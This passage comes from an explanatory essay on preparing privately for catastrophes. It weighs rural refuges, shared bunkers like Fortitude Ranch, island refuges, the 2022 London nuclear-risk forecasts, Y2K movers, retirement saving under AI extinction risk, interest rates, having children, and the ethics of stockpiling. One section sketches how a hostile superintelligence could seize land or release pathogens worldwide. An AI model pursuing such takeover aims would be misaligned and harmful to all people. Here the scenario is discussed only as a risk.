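| Joining a shared retreat | Stored food, guards and company at a lower price | The same journey; too little farmland; failure of the company |

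### What happened to rural areas in past pandemics?

The countryside protected people from COVID-19 only for a while. *Territorial differences in the spread of COVID-19* found that excess deaths (those above the number expected from earlier years) were higher in urban regions during Europe's first wave. American cities also had higher death rates at first, but the cumulative rate in rural counties overtook the urban rate on 12 December 2020, according to *Associations between COVID-19 therapies and outcomes in rural and urban America*. By January 2023, 411 in every 100,000 rural residents had died, compared with 301 in urban counties.

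A delay can save lives if it lasts until a vaccine arrives, but the average rural county lost its advantage in COVID-19 deaths two days before Americans began receiving vaccines on 14 December 2020. In South Carolina, rural counties had more confirmed cases per head than urban ones by early September, though *Urban-rural differences in COVID-19 exposures and outcomes in the South* found the difference wasn't statistically significant.

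The gap then widened. *COVID-19 Mortality by Race and Ethnicity in US Metropolitan and Nonmetropolitan Areas* shows that between the first wave and the Delta wave of 2021, death rates for Black, Hispanic and Asian adults fell by more than half in large metropolitan areas and rose everywhere else. Among white adults outside metropolitan areas, the death rate in the Delta wave was more than five times the rate in the first wave.

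These averages don't show what would happen to a particular person who moved. Rural Americans have a median age of 51, compared with 45 in urban areas. *Wave-Based Outcomes Comparison of Hospitalized COVID-19 Patients* also attributes their higher risk to chronic illness and health-related behaviour. They were less likely to be vaccinated, too. A healthy, vaccinated 35-year-old who works from home doesn't take on those risks by moving to a village, although the nearest intensive care bed will probably be further away.

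In the influenza pandemic of 1918 to 1920, rural counties in Missouri had the lowest death rate throughout and urban counties the highest, according to *Associations between rurality and regional differences in sociodemographic factors*. The final wave peaked about two weeks later in rural counties than in urban ones. Hospitals could do little for influenza patients then, so living far from one probably mattered less than it did in 2020. The same might be true of an engineered pathogen with no treatment. But a rural family's protection comes from having few contacts, and a city family with a month's food and jobs they can do from home can get much of the same protection by staying indoors.

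Rural people also die more often from everyday causes. *Trends and disparities in deaths involving atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease and stroke-related conditions* found an average of 18.5 such deaths a year per 100,000 adults outside metropolitan areas between 1999 and 2020, and 15.3 inside them, after adjusting for age. *Mortality attributed to complications of surgical operations in the United States* found a similar gap, 6.2 against 4.9, though it had almost closed by 2024. Neither study shows that distance from a hospital causes the difference, since income and smoking also differ between rural and urban areas.

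### Can a household live off its own land?

Four people eating 2,000 calories a day need about 2.9 million calories a year, or roughly 3.8 tonnes of potatoes. A good gardener without machinery might harvest 20 tonnes a hectare, so the family would need about half an acre. If the family plants potatoes in a given bed only one year in four, to keep disease from building up in the soil, it needs nearly two acres, plus land for seed potatoes and for crops that supply fat and protein.

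Working half an acre by hand takes several hundred hours, most of them in spring and autumn. Beginners also lose crops to frost, deer and bad storage. A family that arrives in November will harvest almost nothing until the next summer, so it needs at least eight months of stored food.

Relying on one crop is dangerous even for experienced growers. Many poor families in Ireland lived on an acre or so of potatoes until blight struck in 1845. It ruined several harvests, and about a million people died.

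Tractors save most of the labour but need diesel and spare parts. Rural homes also depend on the grid in ways that town homes don't. A well with an electric pump stops working as soon as the power fails, often hours before a town's taps run dry. Repair crews usually start with the lines that serve the most customers, so a remote farm may wait longest. A hand pump and a wood stove can provide water and heat without electricity, but anyone who needs insulin would still depend on outside supplies.

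In *Negotiating our survival*, Brown (2026) describes survivalists he met in the Arizona desert, which he had reached by public transport. They tried to live as if the city didn't exist, although it was four miles away behind the mountains.

### Getting to a retreat in time

Someone with a retreat has to leave early enough to reach it. Even with days of warning before Hurricane Rita in 2005, some of the more than two million people who fled the Houston area spent over 20 hours on a drive that normally takes four. About 100 people died in the evacuation, more than the storm itself killed in Texas.

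Authorities can also keep owners away from their property. In March 2020, Norway banned people from staying overnight in cabins outside their home municipality, because small rural hospitals couldn't have treated all the visitors. Dare County in North Carolina set up road checkpoints and turned back homeowners who lived elsewhere. On the island of Vinalhaven in Maine, residents cut down a tree to block the driveway of some people from New Jersey.

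Those residents were afraid of infection, and in a famine they would have more reason to keep people out. Collapse Life's *On nomads, tribalism, and letting go* describes how a few people in a village may run both the shops and the council, and so decide whether a newcomer is accepted. The main advantage of moving early is that someone who has lived there for five years and helped clear the snow is much more likely to get help than someone who arrives with a full car at the height of the crisis.

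Joel Lambert, a former Navy SEAL who hosts a survival show, thinks preparedness begins at home rather than in the wilderness, according to Harding (2026) in *Navy SEAL and survival show host Joel Lambert warns Americans to prepare*. His guide covers six to eight weeks of food, water and medicine.

### The 2022 argument about leaving London

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, members of the effective altruism movement, who try to use evidence to do the most good, wanted to know whether to leave London in case of a nuclear war. In March, eight forecasters, most from a group called Samotsvety, published an estimate of the risk.

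They measured the risk in micromorts, each a one-in-a-million chance of death. They estimated the chance of each event that would have to happen for a Londoner to die, then multiplied the results. The nuclear policy researcher Peter Scoblic replied with his own estimates for the same events.

| Step | Forecasters | Scoblic | Scoblic's figure as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia and NATO exchange nuclear fire within a month | 0.067% | 0.10% | 1.5 |
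| If so, a nuclear weapon hits London | 18% | 65% | 3.6 |
| If so, a well-informed resident hasn't been able to leave | 25% | 70% | 2.8 |
| If so, the resident dies | 78% | 78% | 1 |
| Risk from staying for a month | 24 micromorts | 370 micromorts | 15 |

For someone with 50 years left to live, 24 micromorts means an average loss of about ten hours of life. The forecasters thought the lost work and inconvenience of moving would outweigh that for most people, so they advised against leaving.

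Scoblic thought the forecasters were far too confident that leaders could stop a nuclear war from escalating. He also expected evacuees to clog the roads. Two of the forecasters answered that their readers would leave sooner than most people, and that his baseline gave too much weight to the highest estimates. He partly accepted both points, but doubted that many people would follow their plans and stay away for months. The forecasters' reply did less to settle the largest disagreement, which was about whether a war would reach London.

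Zvi Mowshowitz worked through similar steps in *Ukraine Post #8* and included the background risk of an accidental war, which is higher when everyone is on alert. He thought New York was about as dangerous as London.

Scoblic also objected to the unit, saying that turning nuclear risk into lost hours "trivializes the apocalypse" because the loss of a city would change the world in ways a death count doesn't capture. That is a good objection to using micromorts to set defence policy, but the chance of dying is most of what matters to one person deciding where to stay next month. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding the forecasters' 24 micromorts is worth $240, and avoiding Scoblic's 370 is worth $3,700. A Londoner with a friend's spare room in Wales could sensibly have stayed home if they accepted the forecasters' estimate and left if they accepted Scoblic's.

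In October, as Russia's position worsened, Samotsvety (2022) published new estimates of the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine within a month (5.3%), that the conflict would then spread (2.5%), and that London would be hit after that (14%). Multiplying the three gives about 0.02%. The group guessed that readers would lose between 2 and 300 hours of life by staying for one to three months, and recommended leaving if Russia used a tactical nuclear weapon in Ukraine.

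Individual forecasts varied much more than those averages suggest. One forecaster put the chance of London being hit if the war spread at 99.85%, and another put it at 0.2%. When Samotsvety asked directly about a strike on London in October, the combined answer was 0.066%, over three times the figure from multiplying the probabilities of each step. No strike happened, but that doesn't show who was right, because a strike was very unlikely even by Scoblic's estimate.

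### Paying for a place at Fortitude Ranch

A shared retreat costs much less than a second home. Fortitude Ranch, founded by retired US Air Force colonel Drew Miller, had sites in five American states in 2024. West Hawaii Today's *Is there a future in the doomsday economy?* (2024) reports that members paid $2,000 to $20,000 to join, depending on the room, and then $1,000 a year per person. The cheapest option is little more than a bunk bed in a hallway. Bedigan's *A country club with underground bunkers but no tennis courts or pool?* puts the yearly fees for the best rooms at about $2,000 per person.

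In return, the company promises members 2,000 calories a day for at least a year. The 50-acre West Virginia site has guard towers, rifles, chickens, sheep and an underground shelter. Membership grew from about 150 in early 2020 to nearly 800 in mid-2024. Miller claims in Denver7's *Survivalist community in Colorado sees increase in membership in 2020* that his ranches can withstand any kind of collapse and keep members alive for years, but the ranches have never been through one.

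He told Bedigan that the ranches' main defence is their remoteness. He also said few members visit, because most are professionals and the drive is long. In a crisis, members would have to make that drive alongside everyone else leaving the city, then live with people they had hardly met. Only three workers lived at the West Virginia site in 2024, so those three would have to hold it until enough members arrived.

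Food would become a problem after the first year. WGBH's *preparing for the end of the world on a budget* (2020) reports that Miller expects members to live by gardening, hunting and fishing, with 50 to 500 people at each site. Fifty people on 50 acres might manage if they had already cleared and planted enough of the land. Five hundred would have a tenth of an acre each, which is too little even if they planted all of it with potatoes. Hunting wouldn't make up the shortfall. A deer provides perhaps 30,000 calories of meat, so 100 people living on venison would need six or seven deer a day, and other hungry households in the area would be hunting too.

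Hired guards might not stay loyal, and hungry outsiders might attack a place known to be full of food. RTÉ's *Bunker Mentality* retells the writer Douglas Rushkoff's account of five very rich men who asked him how to control their guards once money was worthless. One suggested putting combination locks on the food. Rushkoff advised the men to start treating their staff as friends. Fortitude's members hope to protect one another, which should work better if they already know each other.

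Members also own no part of the property. If the company fails before the disaster comes, they may have nowhere to go.

### Are islands safer?

In a 2020 study, the New Zealand researchers Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson ranked 20 island nations as refuges from an extreme pandemic, based on features such as population, distance from other countries, food and energy. Australia came first, followed by New Zealand and Iceland. These countries also did well in Boyd and Wilson's later work on nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and ruins harvests.

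An island can keep out a disease if it closes its border in time. In November 1918, a ship from Auckland brought influenza to Western Samoa, where it killed about a fifth of the population. Nearby American Samoa enforced a strict quarantine and recorded no influenza deaths.

New Zealand exports far more food than its people eat, but it grows that food with imported fuel, machinery and chemicals. It has imported all its refined fuel since its only refinery closed in 2022. Boyd, Wilson and colleagues calculated in 2024 that, without trade, the country's diesel would last weeks at normal use and only months under strict rationing. Growing enough wheat to feed everyone could take as little as 5.4 million litres of diesel a year, while producing enough dairy would take nearly 39 million. New Zealanders could therefore probably feed themselves if they quickly changed what they farmed, but they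 would still run short of imported medicines and parts.

Boyd and Wilson ask whether a society would survive, not whether a foreigner could shelter there. New Zealand closed its border to almost everyone except citizens and residents on 19 March 2020. An American who owned a lake house there but had no right to live in the country couldn't use it. Peter Thiel could have entered on his New Zealand passport, but owning land there would not have been enough.

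### What is a move worth?

Suppose moving to the countryside costs one person $30,000 a year in lower pay, travel and housing, and cuts that person's chance of dying in some catastrophe by 10 percentage points. If a life is worth $10 million, the move is worth $1 million in the event of the catastrophe, so

break-even probability = $30,000 ÷ (0.10 × $10,000,000) = 3% a year

If the catastrophe has a 0.5% chance each year, the move returns $5,000 and loses $25,000. All these numbers are illustrative.

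How much someone enjoys the countryside changes the result more than most arguments about AI do. Someone who would pay $20,000 a year to live there anyway has only $10,000 left to justify, and breaks even at 1%. Someone who hates being far from friends has a higher break-even point. A family of four that gets the same protection for each member, at the full $30,000 a year, breaks even at 0.75%.

The 10-percentage-point figure is the weakest part of the calculation. COVID-19 killed about 0.3% of urban Americans in three years, so even perfect protection from it would have been worth only about $30,000 to the average city dweller, enough to cover the cost of the move for one year. Moving to the countryside could save one in ten people only if it protected them from something more than 30 times as deadly as COVID-19.

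Country life also adds risks every year. Americans who move there often drive more, and rural roads have roughly 1.7 deaths per 100 million miles travelled. At that rate, driving an extra 10,000 miles a year adds about 170 micromorts. With a 0.5% chance of catastrophe, the move in the example lowers the risk of death by 500 micromorts a year, and the extra driving cancels about a third of that.

A place at Fortitude Ranch costs an average of $1,400 a year over five years at the cheapest rate. If it offered the same protection but the member had only an even chance of getting there, its break-even would be much lower, at about 0.3% a year. The price is easy to check, but the only evidence for the protection is the company's own claims. A cheaper choice for many people is an agreement to stay with relatives in the country, who already know the neighbours.

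### The people who moved before 2000

The closest precedent is the year 2000 computer scare. Many older programs stored years as two digits, and some people feared that on 1 January 2000 computers would read "00" as 1900 and that power, banks and food deliveries would fail as a result. Ed Yourdon, a well-known software expert who had co-written *Time Bomb 2000*, moved from New York to Taos, New Mexico. Gary North, whose website collected alarming reports about the problem, moved his family to rural Arkansas. Developers advertised plots in remote communities to people who shared the fear.

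Some computers failed in January 2000, but the power stayed on and the shops stayed open. Programmers had spent years making repairs, at a worldwide cost of several hundred billion dollars. Countries that did much less also had few serious failures, so the people who moved had probably overestimated the danger as well as underestimated the repairs. Yourdon made this mistake even though he knew far more about software than most of his critics.

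Nobody seems to have tracked the movers, so their total losses are unknown. A family that sold a $300,000 house and later moved back would have paid about $36,000 in estate agents' fees, at 6% on each sale, before removal costs and lost earnings. City house prices also rose quickly after 2000, which made returning harder. Yourdon later lived in New York again, and North eventually left Arkansas for Georgia. Others presumably stayed because they liked it, and for them the move may not have been a mistake.

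People who moved because of the year 2000 problem knew when to expect trouble. They could have rented a cabin for the winter, and by February they knew they could go home. AI risk has no such date, so someone who moves in 2026 and sees no catastrophe by 2030 can't tell whether the fear was mistaken or the catastrophe is still to come. Renting for a year before selling a house would limit the loss and show whether the family can cope with a rural winter.

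### Why no location protects against a hostile superintelligence

Remote places are safer when a danger has limits. A country with a few hundred missiles won't fire one at a sheep farm, and people can isolate themselves from an epidemic until there is a vaccine. The kind of AI that Nate Soares fears would have no such limits. If it needed land, energy and raw materials for its own purposes, it would have a use for the farm too, and satellites already photograph farms everywhere. It could also kill people on the farm without looking for them, for instance by releasing pathogens worldwide or changing the atmosphere.

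A refuge gives its occupants time, which helps only if conditions outside later improve. After a permanent loss of control over AI they wouldn't improve, so a family with ten years of food would be no better off in the eleventh year. Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that even a bunker on Mars wouldn't help rests on the same reasoning. But if a much weaker system wrecked the power grid before engineers shut it down, a family with a hand pump and a wood stove could get through it as they would any other long blackout.

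## Should a high risk estimate change saving, work and children?

People who think no refuge would save them can still plan for a shorter future. Nate Soares has a 401(k), an American retirement account, from his time at Google. TechSpot's *AI safety expert stops saving for retirement* (2026) quotes him as saying, "I haven't contributed for a decade." Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who published the scenario *AI 2027*, stopped saving for retirement in 2020, when he was 28. He told Rob Price of Business Insider in 2025 that he planned to have less money each year, and that he knew many AI researchers doing the same. But he had a substantial sum to draw on, much of it from company shares, which most people who copied him would not have.

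Other people who expect AI to change everything are saving more. Haroon Choudery, who runs an AI start-up, told Price that he saw the next few years as his last chance to build wealth for his children. Even the philosopher David Thorstad, who distrusts grand predictions about AI, has started saving more because of the uncertainty.

Some people are also changing their work. Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* describes the plans of a couple of dozen people who met for a picnic in autumn 2026, in a San Francisco park between the offices of OpenAI and Anthropic. Skye Gunasekaran, who researches AI agents at a software company, was questioning her plan to do a PhD. Matthew Khoriaty had turned down an engineering job at Amazon that paid nearly $200,000 a year for an AI safety fellowship at a third of the pay. Reporters went looking for people like these, so we can't tell from these stories how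 common such decisions are.

### How much is a dollar worth in 30 years?

The hazard rate, or yearly chance of catastrophe, gives a rough idea of how much an estimate like Soares's should reduce saving. A 50% chance of extinction in every decade is about 6.7% a year. Humanity's chance of surviving 30 years would then be 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. At 10% a decade, it would be 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%.

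If savings earn 4% a year after inflation, a dollar grows to $3.24 in 30 years, but the saver has to multiply that by the chance of being alive to spend it. The table leaves out ordinary causes of death.

| Risk of extinction | Chance of reaching year 30 | Expected value of $1 saved now |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | $3.24 |
| 10% in every decade | 73% | $2.36 |
| 50% in every decade | 12.5% | $0.41 |
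| 50% in the first decade, none afterwards | 50% | $1.62 |

A constant risk of catastrophe acts like a higher discount rate, which is the yearly rate at which a person marks down money that will arrive later. For their expected value to match the amount originally saved, savings would have to earn about 7.2% a year if the risk is 50% a decade, but only about 1.1% if it is 10%.

The chance of surviving has to count in deciding how much to save, because a person enjoys a dollar spent today whatever happens later. So Benjamin Todd's advice to concentrate on the scenarios in which one's actions matter isn't a reason to save as if extinction won't happen.

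Saving can still make sense at an expected value of 41 cents, because money is worth more to people who have little of it. Economists often assume that an extra dollar is worth twice as much to someone who has half as much to spend. On that assumption, a person who puts the risk at 50% a decade should save until their income in old age would be about 41% of what they spend now. Social Security, the American state pension, replaces roughly 40% of an average worker's earnings, so an average earner with this belief could reasonably stop saving for retirement. It replaces a much smaller share of a highly paid engineer's earnings, so the engineer would still need to save something.

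If an employer adds a dollar for every dollar the worker puts in, 41 cents becomes 81 cents, and the worker should aim for an old-age income of about 81% of present spending. Trenton Bricken, the Anthropic researcher who stopped saving, said he found it hard to imagine his money sitting in an account until he was 60. But after leaving the job, an American can usually withdraw the money early by paying a 10% penalty on top of ordinary income tax, so a matched contribution could pay off even if he spent it within a few years.

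The risk from AI may also not be constant. It could be concentrated in the few years when AI overtakes people, after which either the catastrophe has happened or someone has found a way to keep such systems under control. Soares's estimate of above 50% covers less than a decade and is compatible with any level of risk after that. If he expects a 50% risk now and almost none later, a dollar saved is worth $1.62 to him, four times as much as if the risk continued at the same rate. Two people who agree about the risk over the next ten years can therefore have good reasons to save very different amounts.

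### What if the world carries on?

Someone who saves $10,000 a year from age 35 to 65, at the same 4%, ends up with about $561,000. Someone who starts at 45 ends up with about $298,000, and would have to save about $18,800 a year to catch up. The late starter has an extra $10,000 to spend in each of the ten years before that, so the loss is real but not ruinous, provided they do start at 45 and still have a salary to save from.

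AI could well take that salary away. People need savings most if they survive into a world with little paid work, when it is too late to start saving. In Maresca's (2025) model, households that expect this save more than they otherwise would, because they want to own wealth by the time labour loses its value, and they accept lower returns to get it. In his plainer account, *Strategic wealth accumulation under transformative AI*, he adds that these households spend less at first but can later spend more, even if the technology never arrives, because they have built up capital.

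It isn't clear that an ordinary household could save enough to live on. When John-Clark Levin published *Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI* on LessWrong, one commenter urged people to accumulate capital before their labour became worthless, and another replied that most readers wouldn't have time to save enough. Saving $10,000 a year for eight years at 4% produces about $92,000, which would yield about $3,700 a year. If shares started to earn 20% a year, the same sum would yield $18,400. In a later model of Maresca's, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), shares earn about that much, over 20 percentage points more than safe assets. But investors get such returns for bearing risk, and a household that picked the wrong companies could lose most of its money.

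Elon Musk said of retirement savings that "it won't matter", in a Wall Street Journal article republished by To Vima, because he expects AI to provide things like healthcare and entertainment. Levin takes a milder position, telling people in their thirties or younger that they will usually do better to spend a dollar today than to keep it until after 2050, because by then they will probably be either much richer or dead.

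Musk is right only if the abundance reaches people who didn't save. A government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but most countries have no large AI company to tax, a point made in another reply to Levin. Land would also stay scarce, so rents might not fall. And AI might produce things that people want badly and have to pay for, such as treatments that slow ageing.

Saving too little is a worse mistake than saving too much, because it could leave someone short of money at 70 with no wages, while saving too much means having missed some holidays. Jeff Kaufman thinks extremely capable AI is probably coming but still saves for retirement, and this seems the better choice for most people with a moderate estimate of the risk. Levin is right, though, that some things can't be put off. He recommends spending more time with elderly relatives, which is good advice under almost any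 forecast.

### Do people who expect to die early save less?

Economists looked for this effect during the Cold War. In *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War*, Slemrod (1986) added a measure of how threatened Americans felt to a standard equation for how much they save. One version used opinion polls, and another used the Doomsday Clock, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists moves closer to midnight when its editors think the danger has grown. He found that people saved less when the threat seemed greater. But a country's mood changes slowly, along with inflation, taxes and much else, so it is difficult to tell which of them changed people's saving.

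Surveys of individuals avoid some of that problem. In *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, Russett and Slemrod used telephone surveys from April and October 1990. People who were more afraid that nuclear war was likely were less likely to be adding to their savings and planned to save less, even after adjustment for demographic, economic and psychological differences. The analysis covered only 431 people, and an unmeasured trait such as impatience could still explain part of the link. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) later reviewed this research in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, but they reported the result backwards, linking fear of war to more saving.

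The same review describes stronger evidence from Malawi, where something outside people's control changed their life expectancy or their beliefs about it. When a new AIDS treatment reached different places at different times, people who could expect to live longer because of it saved more and spent more on education. In an experiment there, people who had been too pessimistic about their own survival invested more in farming and livestock after researchers told them their actual chances. In the United States, Heimer, Myrseth and Schoenle found in 2019 that people who underestimated their chances of survival saved less. In their model, young adults with typically pessimistic beliefs saved 26% less than they would have with accurate ones.

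So people do seem to act roughly as the hazard-rate calculations suggest, but that isn't evidence that it is wise to stop saving because of AI. The Malawians in the experiment had a mistaken belief that mortality records could correct, and no such records exist for AI. Someone who expects only their own death may also keep saving for their children, whereas extinction would leave nobody to inherit.

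### Do interest rates show what investors expect?

If enough people expected AI either to kill them or to make them rich, they would save less and borrow more, and lenders could charge higher interest. Chow and colleagues propose using this to find out what investors believe about transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. In its simplest form the theory is

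r = ρ + g/σ

where r is the interest rate after inflation, ρ is how heavily people discount the future (including the chance that they won't be there), g is the growth of consumption, and σ is how willing people are to move spending from one year to another. If σ is 1, ρ is 1% and growth is 1%, the interest rate is 2%. If AI raised growth to 30%, the rate would be 31%. A general belief in a 10% risk of extinction per decade would add about one percentage point, and a belief in 50% would add about seven.

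Chow and colleagues compared long-term interest rates with forecasts of economic growth, using inflation-linked bonds where they could and surveys of professional forecasters covering 89 countries. On average, when expected growth rose by one percentage point, real interest rates rose by about half a point. Changes in expected growth explained at most a tenth of the changes in rates. In the forum post that came before the paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish observed that rates over 30 to 50 years were low, so either investors thought transformative AI was unlikely in that time or they were badly wrong. In March 2026, Halperin was still discussing why interest rates didn't reflect Silicon Valley's hopes for growth (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026).

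This is useful evidence about growth but weak evidence about extinction, which the bond data don't test. An investor who correctly bets on extinction can't collect the winnings, and so has less reason to study the question than one who bets on rapid growth.

Even the link with growth might not hold for AI. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that growth "is not really one thing". Chow and colleagues accept that if growth brings new goods that people want very much, money will stay valuable and people will have no reason to save less. Uncertainty can also make people save more as a precaution. Maresca's models give different results. In his 2025 paper, the race for wealth pushes interest rates up well before AI takes over labour, but in the 2026 model the rate on safe assets falls to near zero even though growth rises from 2% to 11%.

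Andrews and Farboodi found in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* that long-term bond yields fell around the major AI model releases of 2023 and 2024 and stayed lower for weeks. The falls totaled about 1.5 percentage points. If expecting either extinction or extreme abundance raises interest rates, as the simple theory holds, then investors came to think both less likely while forecasters came to expect AGI sooner.

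Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, repeated the exercise with 47 model releases, 23 of them open, meaning that anyone can download the model. Rates fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the typical closed release and rose by about as much around the typical open one, so the overall effect was roughly zero. He warns that there is little data so far and that release dates may coincide with other news. Interest rates also respond to much besides AI. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), for instance, cite a Federal Reserve governor who argued that tariffs were pushing the underlying rate down.

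So bond investors as a group probably don't expect anything like a 50% chance of extinction per decade. They could be wrong, and many have never thought about it. But someone who stops saving is betting that they are wrong, and ought to have a better reason than their friends' opinions.

### Work and everyday risks

A shorter expected future also makes long training less worthwhile. Suppose a doctorate takes five years and then raises a person's pay for 30. At a 10% risk per decade, they can expect about 24 years of higher pay, and at 50% only about nine. At 50%, the rise in pay would have to be more than three times as large as with no risk to justify the same sacrifice. People who face an early death from illness seem to cut their education short. In one study that Chow and colleagues review, people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage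 points less likely to finish college.

Automation is probably a bigger threat than extinction to the financial return on many doctorates. If AI does the work that the degree leads to, the extra pay disappears even if everyone survives. But some people enjoy research for its own sake, and a doctorate can lead to a job in AI safety. Someone with an offer can ask to defer for a year, which gives up much less than turning it down.

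Khoriaty gave up roughly $130,000 a year in salary to try to reduce the risk, whereas stopping pension contributions protects nobody. His decision is a good one if his work helps, but calculations about savings can't show whether it does. He could also apply for engineering jobs again later, though there may be fewer of them.

Someone who mainly feared unemployment might take the Amazon job and save the salary. Massey Branscomb, an executive at an AI hedge fund, told Price that people without a central place in the top AI companies could lose jobs that would never come back. He may be exaggerating, but p(doom) doesn't measure that risk, so a person choosing between two careers needs to estimate separately how long each job will last.

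Elliot Callender, a protest organiser at the picnic, applies the same reasoning to crossing the road. He walks out while cars are still coming because he thinks saving ten seconds is worth a one in 100 million chance of being hit. If a hit is always fatal, that chance shortens the life of someone with 50 years left by about 16 seconds on average, and of someone with ten years left by about three. So the trade makes sense for someone with ten years left, if Callender has the risk right. But the risk could easily be ten times what he thinks, and then that person would lose about half a minute each time to save ten seconds.

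Levin, by contrast, advises people to take fewer risks. He thinks AI will lead to medicine that keeps people healthy far longer than they now expect, so a motorcyclist who dies at 35 might lose several times the usual 45 years of life.

### Should people have children?

Levin advises "Don't rush into having kids" because he expects fertility medicine to improve so much in the 2030s that having a child in one's forties will be about as routine as in one's thirties now. He also thinks the fear of running out of time makes many women settle for the wrong partner. Fear for the children is not among his reasons. Norman, who agrees with about half of Levin's list, disagrees with this item most. He thinks having children is probably good despite the risk from AI, partly because he sees value in creating new lives, though he wants to think about it more before having any himself.

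A woman who follows Levin's advice is relying on medicine that doesn't exist yet. The French demographer Henri Leridon estimated in 2004 that 91% of women who start trying for a baby at 30 will conceive one within four years without treatment. At 35 the figure is 84%, and at 40 it is 64%. He calculated that the IVF of the time made up for only about half of the births lost by waiting from 30 to 35, and less than a third of those lost by waiting from 35 to 40. Freezing eggs at a young age helps, but it is expensive and doesn't guarantee a baby.

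The child's interests are harder to weigh. A child who would otherwise live to 80 can expect about 54 years of life if the risk of extinction is 10% per decade. That falls to about 42 years if the risk is 50% in the first decade and zero after that, and to about 14 if it stays at 50% in every decade.

For most of history, around half of all children died before they grew up. Few people today would say that those children should never have been born, although their parents had little choice. If a short, happy life is good for the person who lives it, even a high risk of extinction isn't a decisive reason against having a child. But some philosophers hold that we have a strong duty not to create miserable lives and no matching duty to create happy ones. On that view, a modest chance of a terrible end counts heavily against having a child.

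How the catastrophe would happen also matters, because it affects how much a child would suffer. A child who dies suddenly at ten after a happy childhood has lost a great deal but may have suffered very little. A child who grows up through years of shortage, or under AI systems that nobody can overrule, might suffer much more. But if AI goes well, the same child could have a longer and healthier life than anyone has had before, and a parent who considers only the risk will overlook that.

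Kaufman suggests that people ask themselves why they want a child. Someone who mostly looks forward to grandchildren, or to seeing a son or daughter as an adult, might lose most of that if the world has ten years left. Someone who wants to read bedtime stories to a four-year-old would lose much less, and a short horizon gives them a reason to start sooner. The essay *Mourning a life without AI* considers whether a superintelligence could make up for a family that never happened by simulating one. Its author had wanted to watch children discover the world, and writes that a simulation "just isn't the same to me".

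People who work on AI risk also have to consider the time that children take. "Henry", the researcher with the bioshelter, has sworn off dating to concentrate on the work, and gives a third of his income to AI safety charities. In *Raising children on the eve of AI* (2024), Julia Wise, a parent herself, accepts that choice as well as the choice to have a family even if it means less focus on work. But she thinks it would be "corrosive" for the field if going without children became a sign of dedication. People in such a field would find it hard to tell whether the decision was their own.

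People can regret having a child because of AI, or deciding not to. A woman who stays childless for this reason may find at 45 that the world has carried on and it is too late for her to have a child. A couple who have a child only because they think time is running out can't undo the decision, and they may be poor parents if they never really wanted one. Compromise is easier with a pension, since someone can start one late and still get something from it, whereas they must either have a child or not.

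Age should matter more than p(doom) in deciding when to have a child. A couple aged 28 who are unsure can wait three years, learn a lot about how AI is going, and lose very little of their chance of conceiving. A woman of 38 who wants a child can't wait for the experts to agree, and if she thinks a child's life would be worth living even if it might be short, she has good reason to start trying now.

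## Is it right to prepare privately for a danger everyone shares?

A couple's choices about pensions and children mostly affect their own family. Storing food or building a shelter can affect strangers too, because a shop has only so much stock and a neighbour without food may come to the door.

### Does a stockpile take food from other people?

A household that stockpiles can leave others short if it buys at the wrong time. For example, a shop might serve 1,000 households that each buy a bag of rice every ten days. It sells 100 bags a day, receives 100 a day and keeps another 200 on the shelf. If 300 households each buy one extra bag on the same Saturday, customers want 400 bags and the shop has 300. If those households spread their extra purchases over ten weeks, the shop sells about four more bags a day, which the manager can easily order.

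A household that stocked up slowly also helps other people in a crisis, because it stays out of the queues and rescuers can go first to people who have nothing.

Panic buying feeds itself. A few people buy early, for good reasons or bad. Others see gaps on the shelves, conclude that there may be nothing left tomorrow and buy too, which makes the gaps bigger. This can happen without anyone being greedy. It makes sense to shop as usual while you expect others to do the same, but once you expect a rush, it makes sense to join it, as in a bank run.

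O'Connell, de Paula and Smith (2021) studied such a rush in *Preparing for a pandemic*, using detailed records of what British households bought in early 2020. In the days before the first lockdown, demand jumped for goods that keep, such as soap, tinned food and dried pasta. According to Economics Observatory, spending on food staples peaked on 14 March, apparently at more than 80% above its daily average for January and February. Spending on household supplies peaked the same day, at more than 70% above its average.

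Most of the increase came from many more households than usual buying these goods, and very little came from people buying large amounts, so a limit of three packs per customer would have done little to keep the shelves full. It is also hard to blame any one shopper, who may have bought only one extra bag of pasta. But together they did real harm, which probably fell hardest on poorer households. According to a statement from IFS, a British economic research institute, wealthier households increased their buying the most, and people on lower incomes are less able to change how they shop. People who can only afford a week's food at a time have to choose from what is left.

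Sojin Jang, who teaches emergency management at the University of Nebraska Omaha, gave a similar warning during the buying of November 2026. In Sözcü's *Savaş söylentileri market raflarını vurdu*, she distinguishes measured preparation from overbuying, which can cause waste, shortages and higher prices, and particularly hurts poor, older and disabled people. At least one shortage followed. Ready America, a Californian seller of emergency kits, ran short of water-purifying tablets and steered customers to water in pouches, according to CNBC reporting retold in Antena 3's *"Economia Apocalipsei". Teama de atacurile cibernetice a scumpit kiturile de supraviețuire*.

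People who can afford supplies should buy them in an ordinary month. Those who start worrying during a rush on the shops can still fill clean bottles from the tap without taking supplies from anyone else. It also seems fair to buy enough baby milk to last until the next delivery, but not to clear the shelf.

### The fallout shelter argument of 1961

In 1961, Americans argued about a harder case, in which letting a neighbour into a family's fallout shelter might kill everyone inside. On 25 July, during a dispute with the Soviet Union over access to West Berlin, President Kennedy asked Congress for $93 million for fallout shelters. Civil defence officials then distributed 22 million copies of a booklet on family shelters, according to American Heritage's *When Bunkers Last In The Backyard Bloom'd* (2026).

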